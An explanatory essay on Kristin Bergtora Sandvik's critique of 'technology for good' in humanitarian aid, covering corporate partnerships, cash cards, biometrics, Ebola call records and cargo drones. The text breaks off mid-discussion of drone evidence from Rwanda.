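# Kristin Bergtora Sandvik's critique of "technology for good" and humanitarian innovation

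## Humanitarian innovation and the promise of a futureproof aid system, 2009–2016

Kristin Bergtora Sandvik is a Norwegian legal scholar who studies how humanitarian organisations use technology. She holds a doctorate from Harvard Law School, became a professor of the sociology of law at the University of Oslo in 2016, and worked at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) from 2009 until 2025, according to PRIO's staff page, *Kristin Bergtora Sandvik*. Her early work coincided with the rise of humanitarian innovation, an agenda for improving emergency aid through new products, processes, technologies and partners, many of them companies. She became a persistent critic of this agenda, often writing with others.

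Sandvik's criticism starts from the way emergency aid works. Governments fund most of it, and UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) deliver it. People in wars and disasters receive it without paying, so they cannot withhold payment when the aid is bad. For decades, a group of donors led by Western governments provided predictable funding, and the UN coordinated the response. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *The State of Humanitarian Aid* (2026) describes this order as now profoundly disrupted, but it was still intact when Sandvik began to write.

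Humanitarian agencies justify their work by four principles, which ODI, a London think tank, lists as humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. Humanity is the duty to relieve suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means that agencies help people according to need alone. Neutrality means that they take no side in a conflict, and independence means that they keep their work separate from other people's political and military aims. A further rule, "do no harm", forbids aid that exposes people to more danger or abuse.

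Two other terms recur in the debate. "Technology for good" is the claim that a technology, or a company's use of it, serves a social or humanitarian purpose. Critics use "techno-solutionism" to mean describing a political or social problem so that a technical product appears to be its solution. For example, an agency might present a complaints app as the solution for refugees who have no way to challenge decisions about their food rations, but the app alone would not oblige anyone at the agency to reconsider those decisions.

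### From a 2009 study to a world summit

The humanitarian innovation agenda began in 2009, when ALNAP, a network of aid agencies, donors and researchers, published Ramalingam, Scriven and Foley's *Innovations in international humanitarian action*. The study took up a common complaint that evaluations of aid kept finding the same faults. It blamed "single-loop learning", in which an agency corrects deviations from its own standards without asking whether the standards are any good. Innovation was meant to make agencies ask that question. It could change products (a better cooking stove), processes (how agencies stockpile goods), how others see an organisation, or the paradigm, meaning basic beliefs about how relief should work. Since agencies had little capacity for research and development, the study recommended partners from outside the sector, including companies, and a new body to broker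 ideas. It also acknowledged that innovation carries a high risk of failure and that lives can depend on aid. It therefore proposed a culture of "honourable risk" in which agencies would still have to meet minimum standards.

*Assessing the promise of innovation for improving humanitarian performance*, a ten-year review for ALNAP by Komuhangi, Mugo and colleagues (2023), describes the funding and institutions that followed. The Humanitarian Innovation Fund opened in 2011. In 2012 the US aid agency invited businesses into partnerships on hunger, climate and health, and Britain's aid department also committed to innovation. A seven-year British-backed programme worth £48 million began in 2013. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN children's agency UNICEF and the UN refugee agency UNHCR set up innovation units or labs, and the charity World Vision opened a lab in Kathmandu after the 2015 Nepal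 earthquake. WFP's partnership with MasterCard, announced in 2012, became the best-known corporate partnership.

Late in 2014, innovation became one of four main themes of the World Humanitarian Summit, which the UN's emergency coordination office, OCHA, hosted in Istanbul in 2016. On the eve of the summit, Humanitarian Exchange's *Humanitarian innovation* (2016) noted how fast the subject had climbed the policy agenda. The enthusiasm did not last, and Komuhangi and colleagues list several initiatives that closed in the years after the summit, including the Global Alliance for Humanitarian Innovation.

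### Accountability taken for granted

Sandvik published her first objections during preparations for the summit. *Humanitarian innovation, humanitarian renewal?* (Sandvik 2014), a short article in *Forced Migration Review*, treated innovation as the latest in a line of reforms. After the failures around the Rwandan genocide, agencies had adopted the language of human rights to turn charity into something closer to a social contract. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, they had reorganised, with new coordinators, central emergency funds and "clusters" that made one large agency responsible for each area of relief. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, the focus of reform shifted to technology.

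Sandvik argued that the place of accountability, the duty to answer to someone for one's actions, had changed. The two earlier reforms had accountability as a goal, and an observer could ask whether they had reached it. Enthusiasts for innovation tended to assume that using a new technology was enough to produce accountability. This assumption obscured the hard questions of to whom an agency owes an account and what would count as a meaningful one. "We cannot innovate ourselves out of the accountability problem," Sandvik wrote. She also feared that praise for refugees' self-reliance would end by making people in need more responsible for relief than the salaried staff who had come to provide it. The same article nonetheless calls the arrival of private companies as respectable partners necessary and desirable in principle.

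*Humanitarian technology* (2014), a longer article by Sandvik, Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert, John Karlsrud and Mareile Kaufmann, appeared that December in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. It proposed that researchers ask what technology does *to* aid as well as what it does *for* aid. Its most concrete case is a WFP pilot in Kenya with MasterCard and Equity Bank, which replaced food parcels with a debit card. WFP reported that recipients liked having a choice and that the card cost 15 percent less than food in kind. But 74 percent of recipients did not get their first payments, and some borrowed to cover the gap. When the money arrived, most people rushed to withdraw all of it at once, because they did not trust the system and the programme paid the fee for only one withdrawal per cycle. Local agents ran out of cash, and some demanded recipients' PINs or pressed them to buy goods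 in their shops.

Early failures of this kind may be temporary, and the four researchers, who relied on secondary sources, did not compare them with the failures of ordinary food deliveries. Their point about dependence is stronger. A household that relies on the card goes hungry when the network fails. It may also have nobody to hold to account, since people who receive cash aid through a bank are often not the bank's customers and are not party to its contract with the agency. The researchers add that a company benefits from calling its work humanitarian because the label brings good publicity and can help it enter new markets.

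Sandvik's blog posts from these months are milder in tone. Jumbert, Karlsrud and Sandvik (2014), in *New Technology*, granted that people trapped under rubble in Haiti had texted their locations, which volunteers mapped for relief workers. They wanted Norway to use its influence before the summit to secure better protection of recipients' data. Another post, Sandvik, Wilson and Karlsrud's *A Humanitarian Technology Policy Agenda for 2016* (2014), listed empowerment and accountability first among topics for research. By February 2015, Sandvik was treating the private sector as a separate subject. In *Conundrums in the Embrace of the Private Sector* (2015), she traced much of the appeal of partnerships to a belief that market thinking would make relief faster, which companies encouraged in the way they presented themselves.

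### What "futureproofing" means

In March 2016 Sandvik gathered these doubts under the term "futureproofing". She explained the idea in a blog post, *Futureproofing Humanitarianism for Permanent Emergencies* (2016), and at greater length in "Stronger, faster, better", her chapter in Heins, Koddenbrock and Unrau's *Humanitarianism and Challenges of Cooperation* (2016). The term comes from electronics, communications and industrial design, where futureproofing a product means anticipating shocks and limiting their effects, so that it keeps its value and does not become obsolete when the technology around it changes.

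Sandvik begins by noting that the aid sector's budget and activity were growing, yet the gap between needs and the capacity to meet them was widening. People in the sector had begun to imagine a future of permanent emergencies. They also believed that "humanitarian space", the freedom of agencies to work according to their principles, was shrinking. If the work was getting harder and would never end, the system had to become "stronger, faster and better" to last. Agencies were to achieve this by cooperating more, finding new ways to cooperate, and bringing in new actors: new donor states, host governments, philanthropists, companies and volunteer technologists.

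The borrowed word "futureproof" is useful because it raises the question of what is supposed to survive. In the plans Sandvik describes, it is the aid system, while the role of recipients, their choices and their means of complaint is surprisingly vague. She calls this a "care-for-the-institutional-self model of humanitarian action".

Each of the three adjectives in the chapter's title stands for a different logic of reform. Agencies hope to become stronger by extending emergency relief into long-term development work. Sandvik finds this contradictory, because the same agencies insist that humanitarian space must stay free of politics. Development means dealing with states, local politicians and demands for social change, which makes it hard to claim neutrality. She saw no explanation of how an agency would make the switch. Agencies look to companies to make them faster and to innovation,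 above all new technology, to make them better. Sandvik repeats the charge that accountability has been lost in the focus on technology. One of her examples is a Humanitarian Innovation Fund report on a project by the charity Tearfund. The report mentions "beneficiary accountability" but only later makes clear that the beneficiaries are aid and development organisations.

### Companies as partners

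Sandvik says the search for cooperation is ambiguous in three respects: what humanitarians say they want from it, what they really want, and what they can get. Her discussion of companies includes evidence on all three, though she does not organize it this way.

Agencies and donors say they want speed, efficiency, expertise and access to infrastructure that companies already own, such as phone networks. Donors also like low overheads and contracts that need little supervision.

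Sandvik suspects that one of the things agencies really want is relief from paperwork. Donors had imposed results-based management, a system of planning and reporting by measured outputs and outcomes, and many aid workers had come to resent it. They felt they were "performing monitoring" instead of monitoring performance. A subcontract with a company specifies deliverables, so the agency can pass the burden of producing measurable results to the contractor. According to an earlier study she cites, some agencies also saw a corporate partner mainly as a source of long-term funding.

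Aid workers complained to Sandvik of unsuitable products and of companies that used their organizations to get into the larger UN market. Companies complained that they carried all the risk of developing a product for a customer that did not know what it wanted. Agencies replied that they would face the public's anger if the product failed in the field. Fulfilling a contract on time also does not prove that relief has improved, because the donor who pays for the service is not the person who uses it.

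Interviews for the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Uneasy bedfellows* support part of this picture. Almost everyone from the private sector mentioned future commercial opportunities, which were a primary motive for some firms and which others called an indirect benefit. One company that gave free medical care to children wanted to learn about healthcare markets in the countries concerned, though a commercial motive does not make the care worse. *Business Engagement in Humanitarian Response and Disaster Risk Management* (2015), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, separates functional arguments about what collaboration can achieve from normative ones about the place of companies in humanitarian work. Sandvik's chapter moves between the two. Comparing delivery times could show whether companies make relief faster, but not whether agencies should hand them the task.

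### Evidence of institutional interest

Sandvik calls the chapter "a tentative account" and reports several of its claims as impressions. She draws on her own dealings with aid organisations as well as on published studies. This evidence makes it plausible that agencies hire companies with the hidden motive of shedding reporting duties, but it does not show how common that motive is. To establish the motive, a researcher would need the contracts, the reporting rules from before and after the hiring, and interviews with the managers who made the decision. Confidentiality agreements make this material hard to obtain, as *Humanitarian technology* had already warned.

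Some of the best support for Sandvik's reading comes from people who favour innovation. In 2009, Ramalingam and colleagues warned agencies that if they failed to innovate, they risked losing popular support and being overtaken by new kinds of relief organisation. This argument for institutional survival accompanied a sincere case for saving lives. The ten-year review by Komuhangi and colleagues provides stronger evidence in its accounts of digital data collection and cash aid. Digital data collection spread through the sector partly because it helped those in charge assess needs quickly and get funding proposals to donors sooner. Cash aid has repeatedly proved effective and lets recipients decide what to buy, but it had reached only about 20 percent of humanitarian aid, compared with an estimated 37 to 43 percent if agencies used it by default. The agencies' own mandates and self-interest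 were among the obstacles.

Institutional interest, then, helps explain which innovations succeed. But it can also hinder innovation, a possibility the futureproofing argument mostly leaves out. An agency may protect itself by adopting a fashionable technology or by resisting a change that would give recipients more control.

The same review tests the assumption that new technology brings accountability. Its database covers 540 projects from eight funders. The reviewers found public evaluation information for 21 percent of the grants and could confirm that 34 percent of the projects still existed. Those figures fit Sandvik's complaint that the sector took improvement for granted. They are weaker evidence about motives, since the funders blamed staff turnover, a lack of resources for tracking projects, and the five years or more that results can take to appear.

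At the time, Sandvik wanted to set stricter terms for innovation rather than reduce it. In the PRIO policy brief *How Can Innovation Deliver Humanitarian Outcomes?*, Fladvad Nielsen, Sandvik and Jumbert (2016) called for policies that put the end-user at the centre and reward partnerships between companies and agencies only where these look beyond the short term. Their conditions included accountability, evidence of impact, clarity about ownership and the creation of markets.

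## What markets and technology are expected to do for aid, 2017

Sandvik's earlier work on futureproofing asked what people in the aid system wanted to preserve. Her 2017 article "Now is the time to deliver", in the *International Journal of Humanitarian Action*, examines what the promoters of innovation thought it would achieve and why they expected it to work. The title comes from a growing demand in the field after eight years of new labs, funds and conferences. Sandvik wrote partly as an insider, since she sat on the board of the Humanitarian Innovation Fund and had helped draft ethical principles for humanitarian innovation in 2015.

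### A theory that nobody had written down

A theory of change explains how and why an activity should produce a result, including the assumptions behind it. A programme that trains midwives, for example, assumes that pregnant women can get to the clinic. The innovation field had no agreed theory of change, so Sandvik pieced one together from policy papers, conference documents and studies, looking for what their writers took for granted. Her article is a critical review that covers the expectations of aid professionals, not recipients, and does not test whether any innovation works.

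Sandvik identified a hypothesis in the humanitarian field that markets and new technology would improve aid. Earlier reformers had looked instead to recipients' rights or to better coordination between agencies. Companies and technology had always been present in aid, but in her view it was new for the field to treat them as the causes of improvement.

Sandvik pieced this theory together herself, and no single donor or agency need hold all of it. Some of the people she cites reject parts of it. For example, she quotes a 2009 warning by Ramalingam and colleagues that novelty is not good in itself. Her method is most useful where it exposes an assumption that people can check. The evidence review *The influence of market support interventions on household food security*, for instance, found that people in the sector assumed that supporting local markets made relief more effective, but rarely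 had strong evidence for it.

### How a buzzword frames a problem

Many people had called innovation a buzzword, and Sandvik wanted to know what effect the buzzword had. She drew on the development scholars Andrea Cornwall and Karen Brock, who argue that a buzzword highlights some aspects of a situation and leaves out others, which makes certain solutions look natural. Tom Scott-Smith, an Oxford scholar who published his own critique of humanitarian innovation in 2016, gives the example of Sprinkles, a powder of vitamins and minerals for adding to food. Sprinkles is a solution if the problem is a lack of micronutrients, but it is wholly inadequate if the problem is that families are too poor to buy proper food.

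Sandvik applies the same reasoning to the innovation field's account of itself. At first its promoters said that aid was out of date and that agencies lacked a structured way to innovate. From about 2015, once the new funds and labs were in place, they complained instead that too many small pilots never grew, which people in the field called "pilotitis", and the task became helping pilots "scale". Sandvik describes this as a move from a political vision of fixing humanitarianism to a technical concern with the field "fixing itself".

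Sandvik has a point about the incentives, since a field with its own funds and staff has reason to define problems that more funds and staff can solve. But growth also matters to the people who need aid, because a good water filter that reaches only one camp doesn't help anyone in the others. The field's focus on itself does harm when funders ask how to expand a pilot before anyone has found out whether it is worth expanding.

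### Counting words in three documents

Sandvik compares three documents to argue that the sector's outlook had changed. The *Guiding Principles for Public-Private Collaboration for Humanitarian Action*, which the World Economic Forum and OCHA issued in 2008, give partnerships the goal of relieving suffering and state that they "should not be used for commercial gain". A brief by Oxfam and WFP (2013) on working with local markets extends "do no harm" to "consumers and markets". *Financial Service Providers, Aid Agencies Agree on Joint Principles* (2017), published by the World Economic Forum, announces a set of principles for digital aid payments. The 18 signatories to these principles included MasterCard, Visa, WFP and UNHCR, and one principle reads "Protect, empower and serve the customer".

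Sandvik sees a shift from viewing aid recipients as victims to viewing them as customers, and she sees effectiveness now ranked alongside the traditional humanitarian principles. The table gives her own counts for 2017 and the totals in the texts of the two earlier documents.

| Term | 2008 principles | 2013 brief | 2017 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "effective", "effectively" or "effectiveness" | 1 | 4 | 9 (first two forms only) |
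| "efficiency" | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| "accountability" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "do no harm" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The language of efficiency did increase, but the other rows fit Sandvik's argument less well. She points out that "do no harm" is missing in 2017, though it was also missing in 2008, and "accountability" went up.

The documents also have different purposes. The 2008 text is a four-page leaflet on partnerships in general. The 2013 brief is a technical note that uses "markets" mostly to mean local trade and states that evidence on the effects of some market support is limited. The third document is about payments, where "customer" and "efficiency" are ordinary terms. Sandvik does not say why she chose these three documents or give their lengths, which matter because a longer text will contain more of most words.

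A document can also express an idea without using the usual term for it. The 2008 leaflet tells partners to avoid unintended consequences and not to undermine local economies, which is "do no harm" in other words. Sandvik herself notes that a 2015 OCHA report listed accountability initiatives under the heading of effectiveness. She also says that the older emphasis on empowerment has disappeared, yet the payments principle she quotes includes the word "empower". The Barcelona Principles on digital payments, which according to NextBillion came out of a 2016 workshop of 24 organisations, also use the word and put the empowerment of recipients first.

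Her comparison shows that by 2017 large aid agencies were willing to sign a document that referred to recipients as customers. Showing that the sector's priorities had changed would require many similar documents from different years, and evidence that agencies were also acting differently.

### Customers who cannot pay

Sandvik's analysis of the word "market" is stronger. It builds on Andrea Binder and Jan Martin Witte, who described relief as a "quasi-market" in a background paper for the Humanitarian Policy Group (2007). In an ordinary market, people usually choose and pay for the products they use, and can go elsewhere next time. In relief, agencies are the producers, donors are the buyers, and recipients are consumers who do not pay. Donors have trouble finding out whether they got what they paid for, and recipients, who do know, have few effective ways to complain. A product can therefore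 do well in this market because donors and agencies like it.

Sandvik cites WFP's partnership with MasterCard as an example of aid drawing recipients into the economy as customers. She does not follow the partnership through the quasi-market step by step, but this can be done for its best-documented part, the electronic cards for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. In its 2013 launch announcement, WFP said each card would carry $27 per family member a month, to spend on listed items in participating shops. MasterCard gave technical support and governments provided the money. For 2014, according to the *Economic Impact Study* of the programme, WFP expected to transfer $345 million to more than a million refugees through 300 contracted stores.

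Refugees could now choose their food, including fresh produce that rations normally left out. They could take the card to another store on the list, so they were customers of the shops in a limited sense, but not of WFP or MasterCard. A dissatisfied donor could fund a different agency, and WFP could look for a different payments company, but a refugee could not take the $27 to another provider.

WFP reported visiting households monthly to collect refugees' feedback, and it shared a telephone hotline with UNHCR. A later WFP evaluation judged the regional response from 2015 to 2018 highly efficient, which is the quality that funders in a quasi-market can most easily demand. The evaluation also drew lessons about placing recipients' concerns at the centre.

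Some recipients showed that they preferred cash by exchanging their vouchers for it. A seller in an ordinary market might have concluded that customers wanted a different product, but an earlier evaluation, summarised for the agency's board in WFP (2015), raised concerns about the practice because it made the programme less cost-efficient.

MasterCard's gains were partly commercial, and its managers were open about this. One manager, Gaetano Carboni, said in Marketing Week's *MasterCard and WFP in digital donation tie-up* that the company wanted the initiative to be "a pillar of our image" and of its marketing, not only an exercise in social responsibility. The partnership also included a tool for donating to WFP at online checkouts, which MasterCard promoted to retailers partly for the data it would give them about shoppers. In 2023 the company was still linking WFP school meals to purchases,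 this time by Amazon customers in Egypt who paid with its cards (Mastercard, 2023). Refugees may well have been better off with the e-cards than with food parcels, but MasterCard could benefit from the publicity either way.

### "Game changers" and the humanitarian label

A press release about the same partnership, carried by Zawya, calls it "game-changing". Sandvik defines a game changer as something that alters what is possible in a situation, how people do things and who does them. She finds talk of game changers common around technologies whose makers are still looking for a humanitarian problem to solve.

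Sandvik and her co-authors argued in 2014 that the label "humanitarian" brings companies publicity and new markets. In 2017 she adds, using the drone as her example, that the label matters most when a product is controversial, when its maker needs an accessible place to test it, or when good uses for it are scarce. Carboni's remark is direct evidence that a company valued the publicity. The evidence on market access is more ambiguous. The World Economic Forum's *Enabling more efficient and secure cash-based humanitarian assistance* argues for partnerships partly on the grounds that they can connect poor and remote people to financial systems, which could help those people and also bring payment companies new business. Sandvik does not try to establish how often either happens, but proposes the "indigent customer" as a subject for empirical research.

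Sofie Henriksen later did fieldwork of this kind on technology companies and refugee aid in San Francisco and New York. According to DIIS's summary, *Finding the "sweet spot"*, nonprofits increasingly had to find uses for whatever the companies wanted to contribute, and company strategies changed quickly. Henriksen concludes that such partnerships are likely to benefit the businesses more than the nonprofits, which would gain more from long-term donations.

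### What Sandvik grants the innovators

Sandvik tries to avoid either believing the optimistic claims or dismissing innovation as "a neoliberal hype". She thinks saying that the innovation agenda had no impact would be highly misleading, since it had already moved money, people and attention.

She also credits the field with something "truly new". When agencies register people by fingerprint and pay them by card, each recipient gets a "digital body", the stored data that represent them in the aid system. The documents that call recipients customers also discuss privacy, data protection and consumer protection. They bring new areas of law into aid and update what it means to protect civilians. In *New e-transfer principles a good step towards better privacy practices*, Privacy International also welcomed data standards from the Cash Learning Partnership, a network of organisations that work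 on cash aid, when such guidance was sparse.

Sandvik's most uncomfortable qualification concerns the aid agencies. In December 2016 the European Commission's humanitarian department, ECHO, and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) invited proposals for cash aid to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. Sandvik puts the programme at £80 million, but her source, Parker (2017), and a later study by ODI (2017) both give $85 million. That was roughly €80 million at the time, so she may have mixed up the currencies. One contractor would make all the payments and a separate organisation would monitor them, replacing systems that involved about nine agencies.

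Many agencies objected, fearing a loss of local knowledge and influence and, as a result, lower quality. Sandvik notes that the plan also threatened their own position: "if big cash works, what will become of big humanitarianism?" She suggests that researchers look into whether the aid industry was borrowing the academic critique of markets to protect its interests. According to the CALP Network (formerly the Cash Learning Partnership), UNHCR, WFP and a smaller consortium of NGOs made a joint counter-proposal in January 2017. Over three rounds of changes, they accepted a single budget and a lead agency, but still wanted several agencies to make payments and kept money for food separate from money for other basic needs. The negotiations only partly resolve Sandvik's question, because the organisations could have taken these positions to defend their territory or because they believed in their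 specialised work.

The donors' position in the dispute complicates Sandvik's contrast between efficiency and accountability, because they wanted independent monitoring and a common system for appeals and redress as well as less duplication. ECHO and DFID never made a joint award. The CALP Network reports that in the programme that followed, refugees received one unrestricted payment from one agency, whereas two agencies had paid them before.

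### Scott-Smith and the advocates

Scott-Smith's article "Humanitarian neophilia" (2016) attacks the innovation movement more broadly. Neophilia is a love of novelty. Scott-Smith compares the movement to the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's name for Silicon Valley's blend of countercultural ideals and faith in markets. He argues that the movement breaks with classical humanitarian principles, and that it "overstates the object" and "understates the state" by imagining self-reliant people with clever products instead of governments that guarantee social and economic rights.

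Sandvik shares Scott-Smith's suspicion of markets and technology as remedies, and she cites his observation that the field defines innovation too broadly for anyone to object to it. She says less about the state, which is a gap because a payment card can help refugees buy food, but only a government can give them the right to work. However, her approach can accommodate a market-minded reform that turns out to be good for recipients more easily than his can.

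Advocates of private-sector involvement point to reforms such as cash aid. The World Economic Forum argues that cash arrives faster than goods, gives recipients more control and requires the expertise of payment companies. The Center for Global Development's *The 12 Recommendations of the High Level Panel on Cash Transfers* likewise calls for more unconditional cash and recommends using that expertise. In the CALP Network's *Lost in translation*, a practitioner claims that cash aid in Ukraine would have been slower and smaller without the company RedRose.

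Cash also addresses part of the quasi-market objection, because people with unrestricted money can choose both the shop and the goods. They still cannot choose the agency or the size of the payment, and the money's value depends on local prices. SSHAP's *Key considerations*, a brief on Lebanon and Syria, describes how inflation and unstable markets immediately affected what households could buy with their cash aid. Sandvik had warned in 2017 that a functioning market would not always exist, and that even where one did, some of the most vulnerable people would not benefit from it.

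## Innovation as experiments on people in crisis, 2017 and after

The e-cards for Syrian refugees in Lebanon used a payment technology that shoppers elsewhere already used, but aid agencies were also adopting tools that nobody had properly tested. Sandvik examined these tools with Katja Lindskov Jacobsen of the University of Copenhagen, who had studied UNHCR's use of biometrics, and Sean Martin McDonald, who trained as a lawyer and ran the messaging company FrontlineSMS. *Do no harm* (Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald, 2017) argued that agencies, governments and companies were experimenting on people in crisis without admitting it.

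Their argument starts from the difference between managing a risk and introducing a new one. All emergency aid is uncertain. A nurse who takes a proven vaccine into a war zone may find the road closed, but she knows what the vaccine does. If she took an untested tool, the road might still be closed, and she also wouldn't know whether the tool works. Nearly every other industry with this much effect on people has to prove that a product works and assess its dangers before using it widely. The three authors saw no such practice for digital tools in aid.

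They define experimentation as a structured process for testing whether something works. Much of what they criticise lacks that structure, so it hardly counts as an experiment. They object mainly that people in crisis bear the risks of an experiment without safeguards such as informed consent and independent review, and often without anyone learning much from the result.

### The word "experiment"

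*Humanitarian experimentation* (2017), a post Sandvik and two co-authors wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that calling a tool "innovative" hides the fact that it is untested and sidesteps the laws on human trials. Their longer article adds that "innovation" had become a selling point, so proposals escaped scrutiny they would otherwise have faced.

They also say that the aid sector usually avoids the word "experimentation". UNHCR is an exception. In *Why there's no innovation without experimentation* (2017), the agency's innovation service explained that it had adopted the word that year to reduce jargon. The essay recommends small, cheap trials because they expose bad ideas before an agency spends heavily on them, and it notes that waiting also carries risks. But its six steps for running an experiment, with "real people in an actual setting", do not include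 asking those people for consent or reviewing the plan for possible harm. An agency can evidently use the word openly without adopting these safeguards, so their absence matters more than the vocabulary.

### Colonies, emergencies and "fail fast"

Sandvik and her co-authors trace the lower standards partly to European powers' practice of trying out unproven techniques in their colonies. British officials in Bengal first used fingerprinting to make sure pensioners collected their money only once. UNHCR's biometric trials had a partly similar purpose, since donors doubted the refugee numbers on which agencies based their funding requests.

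The resemblance does not show that the modern systems do harm, and a check on double claims can also protect people who claim honestly. A medical example supports the argument better. In 1994, researchers in Africa caused a controversy by using placebos in tests of a short course of the drug AZT, meant to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. The dispute showed how calling a problem a public health emergency could suspend some of the normal criteria for judging a treatment.

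Urgency has a similar effect in aid. People who feel that "something must be done" focus on the harm of doing nothing and tend to see any attempt as an improvement. They may then accept weaker evidence before using a tool and check less carefully afterwards whether it worked. The authors accept that an emergency can in principle justify faster testing, but only within limits set beforehand. They also question how freely people can consent amid great suffering.

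"Fail fast" is a rule from technology start-ups that means trying many ideas, dropping the bad ones early and learning from each. When a start-up's product fails, its investors lose money, but when a registration system fails in a refugee camp, a family may lose a meal, while the people who chose the system lose very little. Sandvik and colleagues object that such failures mostly harm people who were not responsible for them. They condemn only the failures that organisers could have predicted with more care. UNHCR's case for small trials answers part of the objection, since a small trial puts fewer people at risk, but a failure that matters little to the agency may still be serious for the few people in the trial.

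### Who answers for the harm

Partnerships between the UN and companies make it harder to say who is responsible. The UN has legal immunity from lawsuits over its work. According to Sandvik and colleagues, companies can use that immunity to test new ideas, while the UN can leave research and development to the companies and avoid answering for it directly. This displaces responsibility, so that those who decide on a technology neither answer for the harm it causes nor bear the consequences.

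If an iris scanner wrongly rejects a refugee and she loses a month's food, she cannot sue the UN agency. The manufacturer can say that the agency was its customer and decided how to use the scanner, and the agency can blame the equipment. She also cannot go to another provider in the quasi-market of aid.

The authors cite no case in which a company escaped a claim in this way. Their one example, a UNICEF partnership with IBM during the Zika epidemic, covers what each side contributed but not liability. They leave open whether a court would extend the UN's immunity to a contractor, but the refugee would have trouble finding anyone to answer her either way.

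### Biometrics: harm from failure and from success

Most writing on risky technology had dealt with breakdowns. Drawing on Jacobsen's earlier work, the authors add the harm a technology can do when it works as intended, and they use UNHCR's biometrics to illustrate both kinds of harm.

UNHCR first tried biometric registration in 2002 on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, where refugees had to take part to join a programme for returning home. It later used biometrics at more than 125 sites. In Kenya's refugee camps, network failures delayed, disrupted or cancelled food distributions, and technical faults marked some refugees as "inactive" or "pending", which made it harder for them to get help.

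In Dadaab, a group of camps in Kenya, the danger came from the technology working. The system there compared refugees' biometric data with data that Kenya had collected from its own citizens for elections. More accurate scanners would not remove this risk, because accurate data are also more useful to a state that treats migration as a security problem. In *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies* (2026), Larissa Fast, a humanitarian scholar at the University of Manchester, gives a later example in which data on Rohingya refugees reached the government of Myanmar, the country they had fled. Sandvik and colleagues add that successful trials produced good publicity, which encouraged further use in aid and beyond it. In this sense, trials on refugees supplied citizens of other countries with tested security technology.

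The evidence of failure in Kenya is good, since it comes from WFP and UNHCR's own 2014 assessment. But the authors do not say how many people missed food, or how often the older methods of registration had failed. They show that refugees in Dadaab faced a new risk, but do not identify anyone who suffered from it. Calling a system an experiment after fifteen years of use also uses the word loosely. The authors reply that biometrics had become established while keeping experimental features, but this makes it hard to tell when an experiment would end.

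### Phone records in the Ebola outbreak

During the Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014, humanitarian organisations, academics and journalists pressed phone companies and governments for call detail records, and in some places they got them. These records show roughly where a phone was when its owner used it. Supporters hoped the records would help coordinate relief and speed up contact tracing, which means finding everyone a patient may have infected.

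Ebola spreads through contact with an infected person's bodily fluids. Phone records can place two people in the same area, but they cannot show whether the two touched, or even met, so they cannot show transmission. Nathaniel Raymond, who then directed a Harvard programme on technology and human security, said in an interview with Jerving (2018), *A criticism of the 'innovation narrative'*, that the developers had worked out their model in Korea, where phone towers stand much closer together than in West Africa. Fewer towers make a location less precise. Imprecise locations rule out contact tracing, but they might still show how many people travel between two districts, a use that Sandvik and colleagues do not assess separately.

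The article's taxonomy of harms has three headings: the distribution of harm, scarce resources, and legal liability and damage to reputation. The authors do not apply each heading to the Ebola case, but all three fit it.

- **Distribution of harm** concerns who is exposed to danger and who benefits. Phone users in the affected countries bore the risk to their privacy, since it is easy to re-identify people from call records and intelligence agencies want such data. Some of the organisations asking for the records stood to gain a commercial advantage. People without phones would be missing from the data, so a response that relied on it could overlook them.
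- **Scarce resources** are the staff, money and attention that a project takes from other work. The authors consider this the most serious harm in the Ebola case, worse than the loss of privacy that dominated the debate. The outbreak had spread because Liberians did not trust their health institutions, and responders had treated this as a shortage of data.
- **Legal liability and damage to reputation** fall on the aid organisations. Telecommunications law, data protection law and the law of civil wrongs all restrict the sharing of call records. An agency that breaks these laws can face claims and lose the public trust on which its access depends.

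The authors vary in how firmly they allege illegality. They write in one passage that the effort "broke a wide range of laws", and in another that humanitarians "likely" obtained the records illegally. They cite no court ruling, and their account builds on a 2016 report by McDonald. Raymond said only that the operation may have broken the law, and he named McDonald as his source, so his remark is not independent support. This evidence supports a claim of probable illegality at most.

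Digital tools did help in other parts of the response. Fast describes a text-messaging platform through which organisations learned of rumours about Ebola, answered them by text message and community radio, and changed how they worked. A lack of technology also did harm. Many health workers could not send reports because they had no phone credit or stable internet connection. Others read the missing data as "no cases", which slowed efforts to contain the disease.

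These examples come from a study that Fast wrote with Adele Waugaman for the US aid agency in 2016. Sandvik and colleagues cite the same study to support their claim that digitisation failed to improve coordination and drew resources away from the response. The two accounts are compatible because the messaging platform gave responders information they could act on, while the call records did not provide what contact tracers needed to know. The criticism of call records therefore holds, but it does not apply to the whole digital response to Ebola.

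### Cargo drones before the evidence

Drone makers in 2017 needed flying hours, but safety rules kept them out of most civil airspace in Europe and North America. Africa had less air traffic and fewer power lines. The founder of Zipline, a US company that began delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016, said that proving the service there would "rapidly increase the adoption of this kind of technology in the US".

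In Lilongwe, Malawi, the start-up Matternet spent only one week adapting its drones to the area and making sure they could fly safely over crowded neighbourhoods, then held its first official test flight the next week. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, tried Matternet's drones in Papua New Guinea in 2014 as part of its work on drug-resistant tuberculosis. The drones saved time and local people were supportive, but the team lost two of its six prototypes. The drones had a range of only 28 kilometres, and staff had to change the batteries. When a drone carrying a blood sample disappears, the patient loses highly personal data and the chance of a diagnosis.

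*Using drones to improve care for HIV-exposed children in Conakry* describes a slower approach in Guinea. Before any clinic there relied on drones to carry infants' blood samples for HIV tests, researchers made test flights between two hospitals in the capital and modelled how the cost of drones compared with that of a motorbike.

Sandvik and colleagues warned that cargo drones could be ineffective and waste money. The best later evidence, from Rwanda, contradicts this for one important use. Hospitals there joined Zipline's drone network at different times. In *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, Harriet Jeon, Hummy Song and colleagues compared changes at hospitals that had joined with changes over the same period at hospitals that had not. This helps separate the effect of the drones from general improvements in Rwandan health care.

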